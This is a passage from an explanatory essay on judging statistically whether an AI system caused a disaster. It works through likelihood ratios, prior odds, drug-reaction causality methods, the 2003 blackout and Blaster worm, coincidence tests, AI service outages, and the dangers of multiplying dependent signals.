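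A lag counts against the AI once the ratio falls below 1, which happens after about seven days for the fast mechanism and 25 for the slow one. Drug-safety assessors apply a similar rule. According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, the WHO scale for judging suspected drug reactions rates a case "unlikely" if the delay makes a connection improbable. The last column of the table shows why the analyst should keep some weight on a slow mechanism. Under the fast mechanism alone, a 30-day lag would practically clear the agent, but under the mixture it only cuts the odds to about a tenth of their prior value.

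If the harm is equally likely on every day after exposure, the lag carries almost no information. *The BPgWSP test* (2024) describes a statistical method for finding drug reactions in health records. The method treats a constant risk over time as no temporal association between the drug and the illness, and it lets researchers include what they already know about when a reaction is likely to start.

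### Why rarity belongs in the prior odds

Coverage is the same for a once-a-century explosion as for a routine power cut, so the timing provides the same amount of evidence in both cases, even though the explosion seems more suspicious.

Judging whether an AI caused an explosion means comparing the chance that the AI would cause one that week with the chance that one would happen anyway. For a once-a-century explosion, the second chance is about 1 in 5,200, so the coincidence can seem to favour the AI by 5,200 to 1. That ratio is right only if the AI was certain to cause such an explosion that week, and the chance that it would may also be tiny.

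Rarity enters through the prior odds:

prior odds = expected AI-caused events / expected background events

Both counts must cover the same period and the same kind of disaster. A once-a-century explosion has an expected background count of 0.0016 over the 58 days. If an analyst estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that Astra would cause such an explosion in that time, the prior odds that Astra caused it are about 1 to 160, and a likelihood ratio of 8.3 raises the probability to 5%. For an accident that happens once a month, the expected background count is 1.9, and the same estimate for Astra gives a final probability of only 0.004%.

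The rare explosion is more suspicious than the common accident only if Astra could cause both equally easily. Some disasters are rare because several independent safeguards have to fail first, and those safeguards may stop an AI too. If they reduced the chance of Astra causing the explosion to 1 in 100 million, the prior odds that it did would be about 1 to 160,000, and the explosion's rarity would be no reason to suspect Astra.

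Astronomers also separate the likelihood ratio from the prior odds when they decide whether a gravitational wave and a flash of light came from one source. *Multimessenger astronomy with a kHz-band gravitational-wave observatory* (2021) uses a likelihood ratio for whether the signals coincide in space and time, and prior odds for whether one event could plausibly have produced both. *Coincident detection significance in multimessenger astronomy* (2017) calculates the ratio from how well the two detections agree on time and direction in the sky. Disaster investigators who know which systems an agent could reach can use that information the way astronomers use direction.

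The length of the period does not affect the posterior odds if the analyst uses the same period for the prior odds and the coverage. Over the full 322 days of the calendar, the cap for Astra is 46 instead of 8.3, but there are also 5.6 times as many background disasters. If the longer period adds no disasters caused by Astra, the prior odds fall by the same factor and the posterior odds do not change. *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues, 1986) proves a general version of this result for drug reactions. An analyst who takes the ratio of 46 from the longer period and the prior odds from the shorter one will get posterior odds that are more than five times too high.

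### Setting the prior odds

Nobody has a reliable count of disasters that AI has caused, so the analyst has to calculate the expected number from separate estimates. The figures below are invented for an example in which the analyst suspects that an agent running on Astra caused a large blackout during the 58 days.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operators that gave such an agent control of equipment | 10 | 30 |
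| Chance of a serious error at each operator | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of serious errors that would spread into a large blackout | 1% | 10% |
| Expected blackouts caused by the agent | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| Expected background blackouts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Prior odds | 1 to 40,000 | 1 to 67 |

With a likelihood ratio of 8.3, the final probability lies between 0.02% and 11%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because that would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. If the operators confirmed that none of them had connected such an agent, that would rule out this route regardless of when the blackout happened.

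When an analyst knows only the rough size of a probability, Lane and colleagues suggest using the mean of the range. If the probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the mean is 1 in 2,558. For a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives about 1 in 4,650. That is more than twice the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in 10,000, because the higher values contribute most to the mean.

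Two competent analysts can easily disagree about the prior odds by a factor of 100. If one starts from odds of 1 to 100 and the other from 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 8.3 brings them to probabilities of 7.7% and 0.08%. The timing cannot settle their disagreement because it multiplies both odds by the same number. They should publish the likelihood ratio separately from the prior odds so that readers can apply it to their own prior odds. They should also compare their estimates line by line to find where the factor of 100 comes from, since one line often accounts for most of it.

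Lane and colleagues recommend running the whole calculation with each disputed value and refining only the values that would change a decision. A compromise figure can hide the disagreement. Neither analyst believes the average of the two final probabilities, about 4%, or their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 0.8%.

The calculation can also be run backwards to find the prior probability. A commentator who says the odds of a link are even after a seven-day coincidence with Astra, and offers no other evidence, must have put the probability of a link at 11% or more before looking at the date. Asking why that probability was so high is more useful than arguing about the coincidence.

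### The Bayesian method for drug reactions

Doctors often have to decide whether a drug caused a patient's illness when the illness also occurs without the drug. Lane and colleagues start with prior odds, the number of cases the drug causes divided by the number that would occur anyway. They then multiply these odds by likelihood ratios for the patient's history, the timing, the character of the illness, what happened when the patient stopped the drug, and what happened if the patient took it again. The method later became known as the Bayesian Adverse Reaction Diagnostic Instrument (BARDI).

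One example is a 17-month-old boy with a respiratory infection. A doctor prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin for his ears, and he developed diarrhoea within 24 hours. It lasted throughout the ten-day course and ended within two days of the last dose. In a Montreal study, about 10% of children on amoxicillin had diarrhoea within a week. An estimated 2% would have had it without the drug, so the prior odds that the drug was the cause were 8 to 2, or 4.

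| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | 4.0 | 80% |
| History: a child in day care, in December | 0.36 | 1.44 | 59% |
| Timing: began within a day | 1.2 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Character: lasted until the drug stopped | 3.2 | 5.53 | 85% |
| Stopping the drug: ended within two days | 1.6 | 8.85 | 90% |

Diarrhoea within a day of the first dose was only weak evidence against the drug, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The pediatrician in the group expected 33% of drug-caused cases in that week to begin on the first day. If the drug was not the cause, he thought the infection was three times as likely to be the cause as a coincidental stomach bug. The chance of diarrhoea beginning that day was also 33% if the infection caused it, and 14% if the bug did. The chance of that timing if the drug was not the cause was therefore 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.14,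 or 0.28, and the likelihood ratio was 0.33/0.28.

The boy took the drug because he was ill, so the drug and the illness appeared together. AI deployments often have the same problem. A hospital may connect an agent during a major software upgrade, and the upgrade can break the network just as quickly as the agent can. Coverage is then too low for the denominator, because it assumes that other causes are unrelated to the deployment date. In the earlier example, where a hospital connects agents monthly, a one-day window gave a ratio of 19. If half of the failures that didn't involve an agent came from upgrades made on the same dates, and 60% of those also happened on the first day, the ratio would be about 2.

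The researchers admitted that their first, informal judgment of the case missed the importance of how long the diarrhoea lasted. They noticed it when they listed the evidence by category. Their probabilities were still mostly one doctor's judgment, and the method takes much more work than forming a quick opinion. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* describes the computations as complex and cumbersome, though a spreadsheet version exists. For AI disasters, multiplying the factors is easy, but it is harder to decide whether they overlap.

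### The Blaster worm and the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in Canada and eight American states. Three days earlier, the Blaster worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) had begun to spread through Windows machines. According to eWeek, it started in the early afternoon of 11 August, Eastern time. By one count, Blaster eventually reached more than 1.4 million computers. The timing led people to speculate that the worm had caused the blackout or made it worse, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004).

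A column in Communications of the ACM cited an assessment that any of the four biggest viruses and worms of August 2003 would have been the most significant in an average month. If four such outbreaks start on random dates in August, seven-day windows cover about 60% of the month, which caps the likelihood ratio at 1.7. At a more typical rate of one outbreak a month, the windows cover 21% and the cap is 4.9. An analyst who had put the prior odds of a worm causing such a blackout at 1 to 100 could therefore have raised the probability to between 2% and 5%. That was high enough to justify having computer-security specialists on the investigation, but far too low to blame Blaster.

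The exact three-day lag added little evidence. Staniford and Weaver describe how Slammer, a worm from January 2003, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so a three-day lag would have counted heavily against Slammer as the cause. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) reports that Blaster was still active two years later, so it could plausibly have disrupted a computer on its first, third or thirtieth day.

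The security expert Bruce Schneier made a more detailed case in *Blaster and the August 14th Blackout* (2003), calling the timing "too obvious to ignore". At FirstEnergy, the Ohio power company where the trouble began, the alarm software failed at 14:14, several remote consoles six minutes later, the main server at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Blaster tried about 11 network addresses a second, so it would need about 100 minutes to work through a block of 65,536. Schneier thought the failure times were fairly consistent with a worm moving through such a block. FirstEnergy had also admitted that Slammer had infected its systems in January, which was a good reason to raise the prior odds.

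The sequence of failures was weaker evidence than it looked, because an ordinary software fault could produce the same sequence. After the alarm program crashed, unprocessed events piled up and overwhelmed the server within half an hour, and then the backup failed too. Schneier also noted that Blaster was bringing down computers across North America at 14:14. But Blaster was doing that all week, so a failure at any other minute that week would have matched just as well. He thought it increasingly likely that Blaster was one of many causes, but he did not claim to know.

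The alarm system did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it. Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, took about eight weeks to find the fault. They reproduced the crash in a laboratory by slowing the software while feeding it alarms. Two processes had written to the same data at the same time, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and the company said that the system had run for more than three million hours without it. A fault this rare can still explain the failure, because more than 100 utilities used the system. At one failure in three million hours, one of them would have it about every three and a half years.

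The US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, citing poor communications, inadequate training and its failure to trim trees near power lines. It found no evidence that worms or viruses had affected the power systems of the companies directly involved. Its security team decided not to examine logs from routers, firewalls or the control system, so it had less evidence about indirect effects than about the alarm fault. The *Communications of the ACM* column cited a press report that Blaster had slowed communication lines between utilities' data centres that day.

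An analyst could have handled these two routes separately. Suppose infection of the alarm system made up four-fifths of the probability that Blaster was to blame, and slower communications the other fifth. Learning that the alarm system did not run on Windows would rule out the infection route and cut the odds from about 1 to 20 down to about 1 to 100, cancelling the increase from the three-day gap.

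## Testing a series of releases and disasters

In 2026, most days came soon after some AI release, so the timing of one disaster could be only weak evidence linking it to a release. A record of many disasters can give stronger evidence, because an analyst can compare the number that followed releases with the number expected by chance.

Suppose a regulator lists 40 payment outages in a year, and the windows after one developer's releases cover 30% of the days. If the releases had no effect, about 12 outages (40 × 0.30) would fall inside the windows. The regulator counts 18. The *rate ratio* (RR) is the rate of outages inside the windows divided by the rate outside them:

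RR = (18/0.30) / (22/0.70) = 60/31.4 = 1.9

If each outage independently has a 30% chance of falling inside a window, the binomial distribution gives a 3.2% chance of 18 or more. A count of exactly 18 is 7.3 times as probable if the true rate ratio is 1.9 as it is if releases have no effect. No other ratio gives a higher figure, so the likelihood ratio for a link is at most 7.3, which raises prior odds of 1 to 100 to a probability of about 7%. The 3.2% result therefore does not mean that releases are 96.8% likely to raise the rate. The rough 95% range for the rate ratio is 1.0 to 3.6.

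### Event coincidence analysis

Donges, Schleussner and colleagues turned this kind of count into a general method with two rates in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015). The *precursor coincidence rate* is the share of disasters with at least one release in the window before them. For the regulator, this is 18/40, or 45%. The *trigger coincidence rate* is the share of releases with at least one disaster in the window after them. If developers release something almost every day, nearly every disaster will have a precursor, even if hardly any release has a disaster in the window after it.

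The analyst then compares these rates with the rates expected by chance. For the precursor rate, the chance rate is the coverage. When both sets of dates are treated as random, the binomial calculation requires the disasters to be much further apart than the window is long. Forty outages in a year are only about nine days apart on average, which is too close for a seven-day window. In such cases, Donges and colleagues simulate random dates many times and count how often the simulated rates are at least as high as the real ones. The regulator's calculation avoids this problem by keeping the actual release dates and treating only the outages as random.

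The researchers tried the method on floods and epidemics, using EM-DAT's records of 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics from 1950 to 2009. About 20% of epidemics had a flood in the same country in the month before, and about 7% of floods had an epidemic in the month after. Random dates rarely produced rates as high. The excess over random dates disappeared with windows longer than three months but returned with windows of 9 to 13 months. They caution that the excess at 9 to 13 months may only reflect floods and epidemics in successive rainy seasons.

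Their random dates were also equally likely to fall in any year, although disaster records improved greatly over those six decades. Recorded floods and epidemics probably both cluster in the later years, which would produce more chance matches than the simulation allowed for. A test of AI releases and AI-related failures would have the same weakness, because people have been recording more of both.

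### Shifting the release calendar

A permutation test avoids some of these problems by keeping the real dates and changing only how the two series line up:

1. Count the outages inside the real windows.
2. Move every release one week later, carrying any date that passes the end of the year back to the beginning.
3. Count the outages inside the shifted windows.
4. Repeat for every possible number of weeks.
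5. Calculate the share of calendars, including the real one, with at least as many outages inside the windows as the real one.

Moving the releases by whole weeks keeps Tuesday releases on Tuesdays and leaves nearly all the gaps between them unchanged. The outages stay where they are, so any bunching among them remains. For the regulator, these shifts give 52 possible calendars, including the real one. If 18 or more outages fall inside the release windows in the real calendar and two others, the probability of getting that many by chance is 3/52, or 5.8%, nearly twice the binomial figure. Bunching could explain the difference. If the 40 outages were 20 pairs, each with a shared cause, the chance of nine or more pairs falling inside the windows would be 11%.

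However, a shift of several months can move a busy spring of releases into the New Year holidays, when outages may be rarer. The analyst can limit the shifts to four weeks in either direction, but that leaves only nine calendars and a lowest possible result of 1/9, or 11%. With three years of data, the analyst can shift each year separately, which gives 729 combinations. For long records, Donges and colleagues suggest shuffling the gaps between events instead.

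### The self-controlled case series

When organisations connect the same agent on different dates, the analyst can compare each organisation with itself. Vaccine researchers call their version of this mirror-window method the *self-controlled case series*. Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker (2016) explain in *Self-controlled case series methods* that it needs data only on those who had the event. For each of them, the analyst sets an observation period, marks the days when the exposure could have had an effect, and uses the rest as the baseline. The analyst then divides the period further by age or season, assigns each event to its interval, and estimates how much higher the event rate was on exposed days than on baseline days.

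*The self-controlled case series method* (Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues, 2005) works through an example with ten children from Oxford who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. The suspected cause was a strain of mumps virus in the MMR vaccine. Because the virus takes time to multiply, the researchers chose days 15 to 35 after vaccination as the risk period. Nine of the children had a risk period during that year, and five of the ten cases fell within one. The calculation takes as given that each child fell ill that year and uses only the timing of the illness. After adjustment for age, the rate of meningitis was 12 times as high in the risk period as at other times.

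Without the adjustment for age, the same data give a ratio of about 20. Nine of the ten cases and all the risk periods fell in the first half of the year of life studied, so some of the apparent effect came from age. A larger dataset confirmed the link, and the UK changed the vaccines it used.

Applied to AI, the method could cover 30 hospitals that each had one network failure in the year they connected an agent. If five failures came within 14 days of connection and 25 came in the other 351 days, the rate ratio is (5/14)/(25/351), or about 5. Because each hospital is compared with itself, anything constant over the year, such as an old network or a small technical staff, cancels out. Petersen and colleagues describe a study that found 30% more heart attacks in patients taking the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel with a stomach-acid drug than in patients taking clopidogrel without one. The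 excess disappeared when the researchers compared the same patients at different times. Patients who took both drugs had probably been less healthy to begin with.

The main limitation is that the method assumes a failure does not change when, or whether, the exposure happens. If hospitals wait two weeks after a failure before connecting an agent, the baseline will be too low, as can happen with a mirror window. The analyst can remove the two weeks before each connection from the baseline, which lowers the ratio from 5 to 4.8. If a failure makes a hospital abandon its plans to connect an agent, the analyst can start each hospital's observation period on the day of connection, leaving out hospitals that never connected one.

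The method is better suited to connections and staged rollouts than to a public release, which gives everyone the same exposure date.

### From a rate ratio to a single outage

The *attributable fraction* is the share of outages inside the windows that exceeds what the outside rate would produce:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1)/RR = 0.9/1.9 = 48%

At the outside rate, 9.4 outages would have fallen inside the windows, so the other 8.6 of the 18 are extra. (The figure of 12 is higher because it spreads all 40 outages evenly over the year, including any that releases caused.)

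The 48% figure does not by itself give the chance that a release caused any particular one of the 18 outages. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls treating such a figure as the probability of causation without qualification one of the most common errors experts make when advising courts. An American court reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. It held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, there was a better than even chance that the vaccine had caused a given case, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*.

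The reason is that an exposure can bring forward an event that would have happened anyway. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have done so. These totals are consistent with two explanations. The radiation may have caused six new cases and left the others alone, in which case it contributed to 25% of the 24 cases. Or it may have made all 24 cases occur five years early, moving six of them into the 20-year period from just after it, in which case it contributed to every case.

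The regulator's figures are just as ambiguous. Releases may have added 8.6 outages to the year, which is 48% of the 18 inside the windows. Alternatively, all 40 outages might have happened anyway, 12 inside the windows and 28 outside, and the extra load after releases might have made six failing systems break down early enough to fall inside a window. In that case, the year's total did not change, and releases affected the timing of at least a third of the 18 outages. That share would rise to 100% if releases also hastened the other 12 by a few hours or days within the same windows. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 48%.

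Even if releases only add outages, 48% is the average probability across all 18 outages. The probability should be higher for an outage at a company that gave the new model access to its servers than for one at a company that uses no AI. The analyst can start each case at odds of RR − 1, here 0.9 to 1, and then multiply by likelihood ratios for the evidence specific to that case. The analyst should not count the timing again, because the rate ratio already includes it.

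### Weekdays, holidays and launch traffic

Software companies tend to make risky changes on working days, when AI developers also release models, and to avoid them over holidays. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, traces ten to new code or settings, including one in which someone accidentally installed year-old settings. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues report in *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) that web and cloud services now fail more often on weekdays, and suggest that new software versions are the reason.

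This could account for much of the regulator's excess. Suppose the windows are short and cover 40% of working days and 5% of weekend days, which is still 30% of all days. If 36 of the 40 outages fall on working days, the expected number inside the windows is 36 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.05, or 14.6 instead of 12. The chance of 18 or more rises from 3% to about 16%. If all 18 outages inside the windows were on working days, the rate ratio for those days is only (18/0.40)/(18/0.60), or 1.5.

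The source of the outage data can exaggerate the pattern. Talluri and colleagues found that GitHub's engineers noticed a failure at 4:06 a.m. UTC on 13 July 2020, but users reported it only after they started work in the morning. A count based on complaints may miss failures that happen at night or on a Sunday.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) studies the opposite question, how outages at AI companies affect other people's work, and shows how to adjust for the calendar. Wu's model predicts the number of traders who release new trading software on the Ethereum blockchain each day. It multiplies a baseline by one factor for the day of the week, another for the month, and others for the hours of AI disruption on that day and the three days before. A separate hourly model compares hours within the same date. Wu also checks software unrelated to trading, which showed no drop during AI outages. Someone studying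 AI releases could use the same model, replacing hours of disruption with release windows.

Traffic at launch is harder to adjust for, because the release itself causes it. If a chatbot fails because a million people try the new model at once, the release caused the failure even though nothing was wrong with the model. An analyst who suspects that the model caused damage should remove the effect of traffic, for example by comparing popular launches with quiet releases to software developers, but one who wants to know whether launches are risky should leave it in.

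### Many tests and few disasters

An analyst who tries five kinds of disaster with four windows each has run 20 tests. If the tests are independent and releases have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will fall below 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25%. The regulator would then need 21 outages inside the windows instead of 18.

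That correction is too strict when the tests overlap, as they do when a 14-day window contains a seven-day one. Donges and colleagues tested many window lengths and considered the correction unsuitable for their data. They instead simulated unrelated series and found that four false results at the 99% level would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. An analyst who chooses one kind of disaster and one window in advance needs no correction.

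A test may also miss a real effect. With windows covering 30% of days and a 5% threshold, the chance of detecting an effect is as follows.

| True rate ratio | 10 disasters | 40 disasters | 160 disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 27% | 75% |
| 2 | 29% | 62% | 99% |
| 3 | 54% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

With ten disasters, the test would miss a doubling of the rate about seven times in ten, so a negative result would be little reassurance.

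Because catastrophes are rare, analysts may count small failures instead. If the regulator's outages have the same heavy tail as North American blackouts, only about four of the 40 are more than ten times the minimum size, and all four would have to fall inside the windows to give a result below 5%. Using all 40 to judge the largest assumes that releases multiply the rates of small and large failures equally. This is plausible if large failures are small ones that happened to spread, but doubtful if safeguards stop most of an agent's mistakes from spreading. The assumption fails for a deliberate attack that has no minor version. Calculating the ratio separately for small and medium failures is a partial check. If the ratio falls as size increases, the analyst has no reason to apply the overall ratio to catastrophes.

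### Outages at AI companies

The best data on failures around AI releases are about the AI services themselves. Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, counted the days when a service received more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Across four AI services in the United States, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

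Claude's total partly reflects its growth. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude received almost no reports in early 2025. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole study, those quiet months lowered the threshold for 2026. ChatGPT had far larger spikes, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its median was also high. Most of Claude's disruptions may also have been short or partial. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Claude's programming interface at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption.

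ICT Business reports that Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand, model releases and general instability. Releases alone cannot explain most of them. The 2026 calendar lists two Claude releases in that quarter, on 5 and 17 February. The seven-day windows after them cover only 14 days, so at least 25 of the 39 disruption days fell outside those windows. Reports also nearly tripled from February to March, although the calendar lists no Claude release in March, a pattern that rapid growth in use fits better.

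*What Complex Failure Modes at Anthropic and X Reveal* (Hicks and Collins), from Cisco's monitoring service ThousandEyes, discusses three Claude failures on 8, 10 and 13 April 2026. It offers a "strong hypothesis" that they were connected with the rollout of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and calls the timing "telling", though Anthropic had not confirmed a connection. Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February, 50 days before the first failure. Between 5 February and 12 September, all but seven days fell within 50 days of a Claude release in the calendar, so a failure within 50 days of a release is almost no evidence that the two are connected.

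The better evidence for a connection with Sonnet 4.6 is that the failure on 8 April affected only the servers behind that model. The other two failures are harder to connect with it. On 10 April several models failed while Claude Opus kept working, and on 13 April people could not log in although the models were running normally. Hicks and Collins also suggest that heavy traffic contributed, because problems often cluster when Europeans and Americans are online at the same time.

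None of this is evidence that a new model harms anyone else's systems. An overloaded login server and an agent breaking into a power company are unrelated problems, even if both happen on a launch date. If a release had damaged infrastructure that many companies share, several unrelated services should have failed at the same time. ThousandEyes used that reasoning when reports blamed the internet company Cloudflare for an outage at X on 2 April. Only X had failed, because of a fault in its own software.

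Outages at AI companies can still delay new work by people who rely on them. Wu found that on the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of Ethereum traders releasing new trading software fell to about two-thirds of the usual level, then recovered within days. Trading programs that were already running continued as normal.

Such disruptions are also so common that a disaster coinciding with one is weak evidence of a link. Wu counts 709 disruptions that lasted between one hour and a day, at 17 AI developers over 650 days. If they began at random times, about two-thirds of all disasters would happen within 24 hours after one began.

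## Combining several weak signals

After a disaster, people often notice several suspicious things at once, such as a recent model release, agents behaving oddly, and an AI service failing on the same day. Together, these signals can be strong evidence that an AI caused the disaster, but only if they are independent. If a busy launch week produced all three, they are only slightly stronger evidence together than one would be alone.

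### Weight of evidence

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of two signals if the signals are *conditionally independent*. This means that, assuming the AI caused the disaster, learning one signal does not change the probability of the other, and that the same is true assuming the AI did not cause it.

The statistician I. J. Good preferred to add the logarithms of likelihood ratios, which *Weight of Evidence* calls by that name. He and Alan Turing used these weights during the Second World War to break the German navy's Enigma cipher. Turing measured them in *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, and a ratio below 1 has a negative weight. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest difference that people could perceive.

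Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, gives a rule that holds even when signals depend on each other:

weight of A and B = weight of A + weight of B given A

If B only repeats A, B is certain once A is known, whatever the cause, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its weight is zero. Good's example is a jury that treats the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence of guilt. The jury will also hear the reasons for the trial as evidence, so it would count them twice. An analyst makes the same mistake by raising the prior odds because everyone suspects the AI, and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio for the timing that made them suspicious.

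Even when weights of evidence are added correctly, the total can favour the wrong explanation. Turing found that when the total weight follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. If the evidence favours the true explanation by 9 decibans on average, a likelihood ratio of about 8, the standard deviation is also about 9, and the total favours the wrong explanation about one time in six.

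### Three signals in a launch week

Suppose a city's emergency phone line fails. A developer released a model in the previous week, agents behaved oddly, and an AI service failed on the same day. The table gives each signal's probability. Its figure of 0.72 for a recent release is close to the coverage in the 2026 calendar.

| Signal | If the AI caused the failure | If not, with independent signals | Ratio | If not, given the signals above | Ratio |
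|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent release | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| Odd agent activity | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| AI service failure | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.065 | 9.4 | 0.23 | 2.6 |

If the signals are independent, their weights of 1.20, 4.26 and 4.26 decibans add up to 9.72, a likelihood ratio of 9.4. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability that the AI was the cause rises to about 9%.

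The last two columns assume that launches make the signals more likely to occur together. Each signal is as common as before, but all three appear together on 23% of days without AI involvement, up from 6.5%. The ratio falls to 2.6 and the final probability to less than 3%. An AI service failure adds no evidence here, because it is just as likely after a release and odd activity whether or not the AI caused the phone failure.

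A small network of boxes and arrows makes the dependence easier to see. One box stands for the cause of the phone failure and another for a major launch. Each has an arrow to each of three other boxes, one for each signal. A launch includes a release, puts new agents to work and sends a rush of users to the servers. Even if the analyst knows that a flood destroyed the phone cables, a report of odd agent activity makes a launch more likely, which makes an AI service failure more likely.

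The table's figures could arise if a major launch affected 30% of days. On those days, a recent release would be certain, and the probability would be 90% for odd activity and 85% for a service failure. On other days, the three probabilities would be 60%, 4% and 6%. Once the analyst knows that the phone line failed during a major launch, the chance of seeing all three signals without AI involvement is 77% (0.90 × 0.85), so their combined likelihood ratio can be at most 1.3. The right comparison is therefore with other launch weeks rather than an average week.

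The disaster can also cause one of the signals. A blackout may shut down a data centre and the AI service running there. The service would then have failed whatever caused the blackout, so its failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Even if nobody knows how strongly the signals depend on each other, their separate probabilities set a lower limit on the combined ratio. Without AI involvement, all three signals can appear together at most 30% of the time, because two of them are no more common than that. If the AI was the cause, they must appear together at least 55% of the time, since the chances of missing each one are 5%, 20% and 20%. The combined ratio is therefore at least 0.55/0.30, or 1.8. It has no upper limit, because if the signals rarely appear together without AI involvement, the combined ratio can exceed the product of the separate ratios. For example, if a service failure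 normally stopped all the agents, odd agent activity during a failure would be especially hard to explain without AI involvement.

### Four AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini within about half an hour. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rarely go down together. However, the four reported failures were probably not separate events.

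Claude and Grok began to fail about seven minutes apart, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceXAI did not name the "compute partners" affected by its Memphis outage, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic leases computing capacity from SpaceXAI. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) puts the rent for one data centre at $1.25 billion a month.

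If two unrelated failures start at random times on the same day, the chance that they start within half an hour of each other is about 4%. Such close timing is therefore up to 24 times as likely if the failures share a cause, and the lease already makes a shared cause plausible. The Claude and Grok failures probably had a shared cause, though Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue" and did not confirm a link.

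OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour after the problems with Claude and Grok, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). It is not clear that Gemini failed at all, since Google acknowledged no general outage and its cloud status history showed none. People who have just seen three chatbots fail may be quick to report trouble with a fourth. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, but it blamed them on the faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, so its failure was not separate evidence.

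Suppose each of the four services has a noticeable failure on 10% of days. If the failures are independent, all four services fail on the same day one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the Memphis outage caused both the Claude and Grok failures, and Gemini did not fail, only two separate failures remain. Two independent failures fall on the same day one day in 100, or three or four times a year.

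Anyone investigating a disaster on that date could make the same error by treating the four AI service failures as independent. If each has a ratio of 2.7, multiplying the ratios gives about 51, but if one fault caused all four failures, the combined ratio is only 2.7. Something unrelated to AI could also have caused both the disaster and the AI failures. Early reports mentioned trouble at services with no link to AI, and Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* raised the possibility of a fault in international internet routing. CircleID found no evidence of such a shared failure, and Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time.

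### Signals found after the event

People usually search for signals after a disaster, and they report the ones they find. The possibilities might include a benchmark record, a resignation at an AI company, a leaked memo and a researcher's warning. If there are 20 possible signals and each independently has a 10% chance of appearing near any given date, the average date has two. The chance of three or more is

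1 − 0.9^20 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 − 190 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^18 = 32%

A journalist could list three suspicious signals for almost a third of all dates, so an article that does this may look more convincing than it is.

Coincidences found this way may also overlap, and then their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together, as *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* points out.

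Signals that did not appear are also evidence. If each of the 20 signals has a 30% chance of appearing when an AI caused the disaster and a 10% chance otherwise, each signal that appears has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each that does not has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. When three signals appear and 17 do not, the combined ratio is 0.38, which is evidence against the AI having caused the disaster. Counting only the three that appeared would give a ratio of 27. The combined ratio is 1.5 if four of the 20 signals appear and 5.6 if five do.

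### The case of Lucia de Berk

The Dutch murder case against Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse, combined a faulty multiplication with selective evidence. A court convicted her in 2003 of murdering four patients, and an appeal court raised the number to seven the next year. According to the statistical evidence at her trial, the chance of so many deaths and resuscitations during her shifts was 1 in 342 million.

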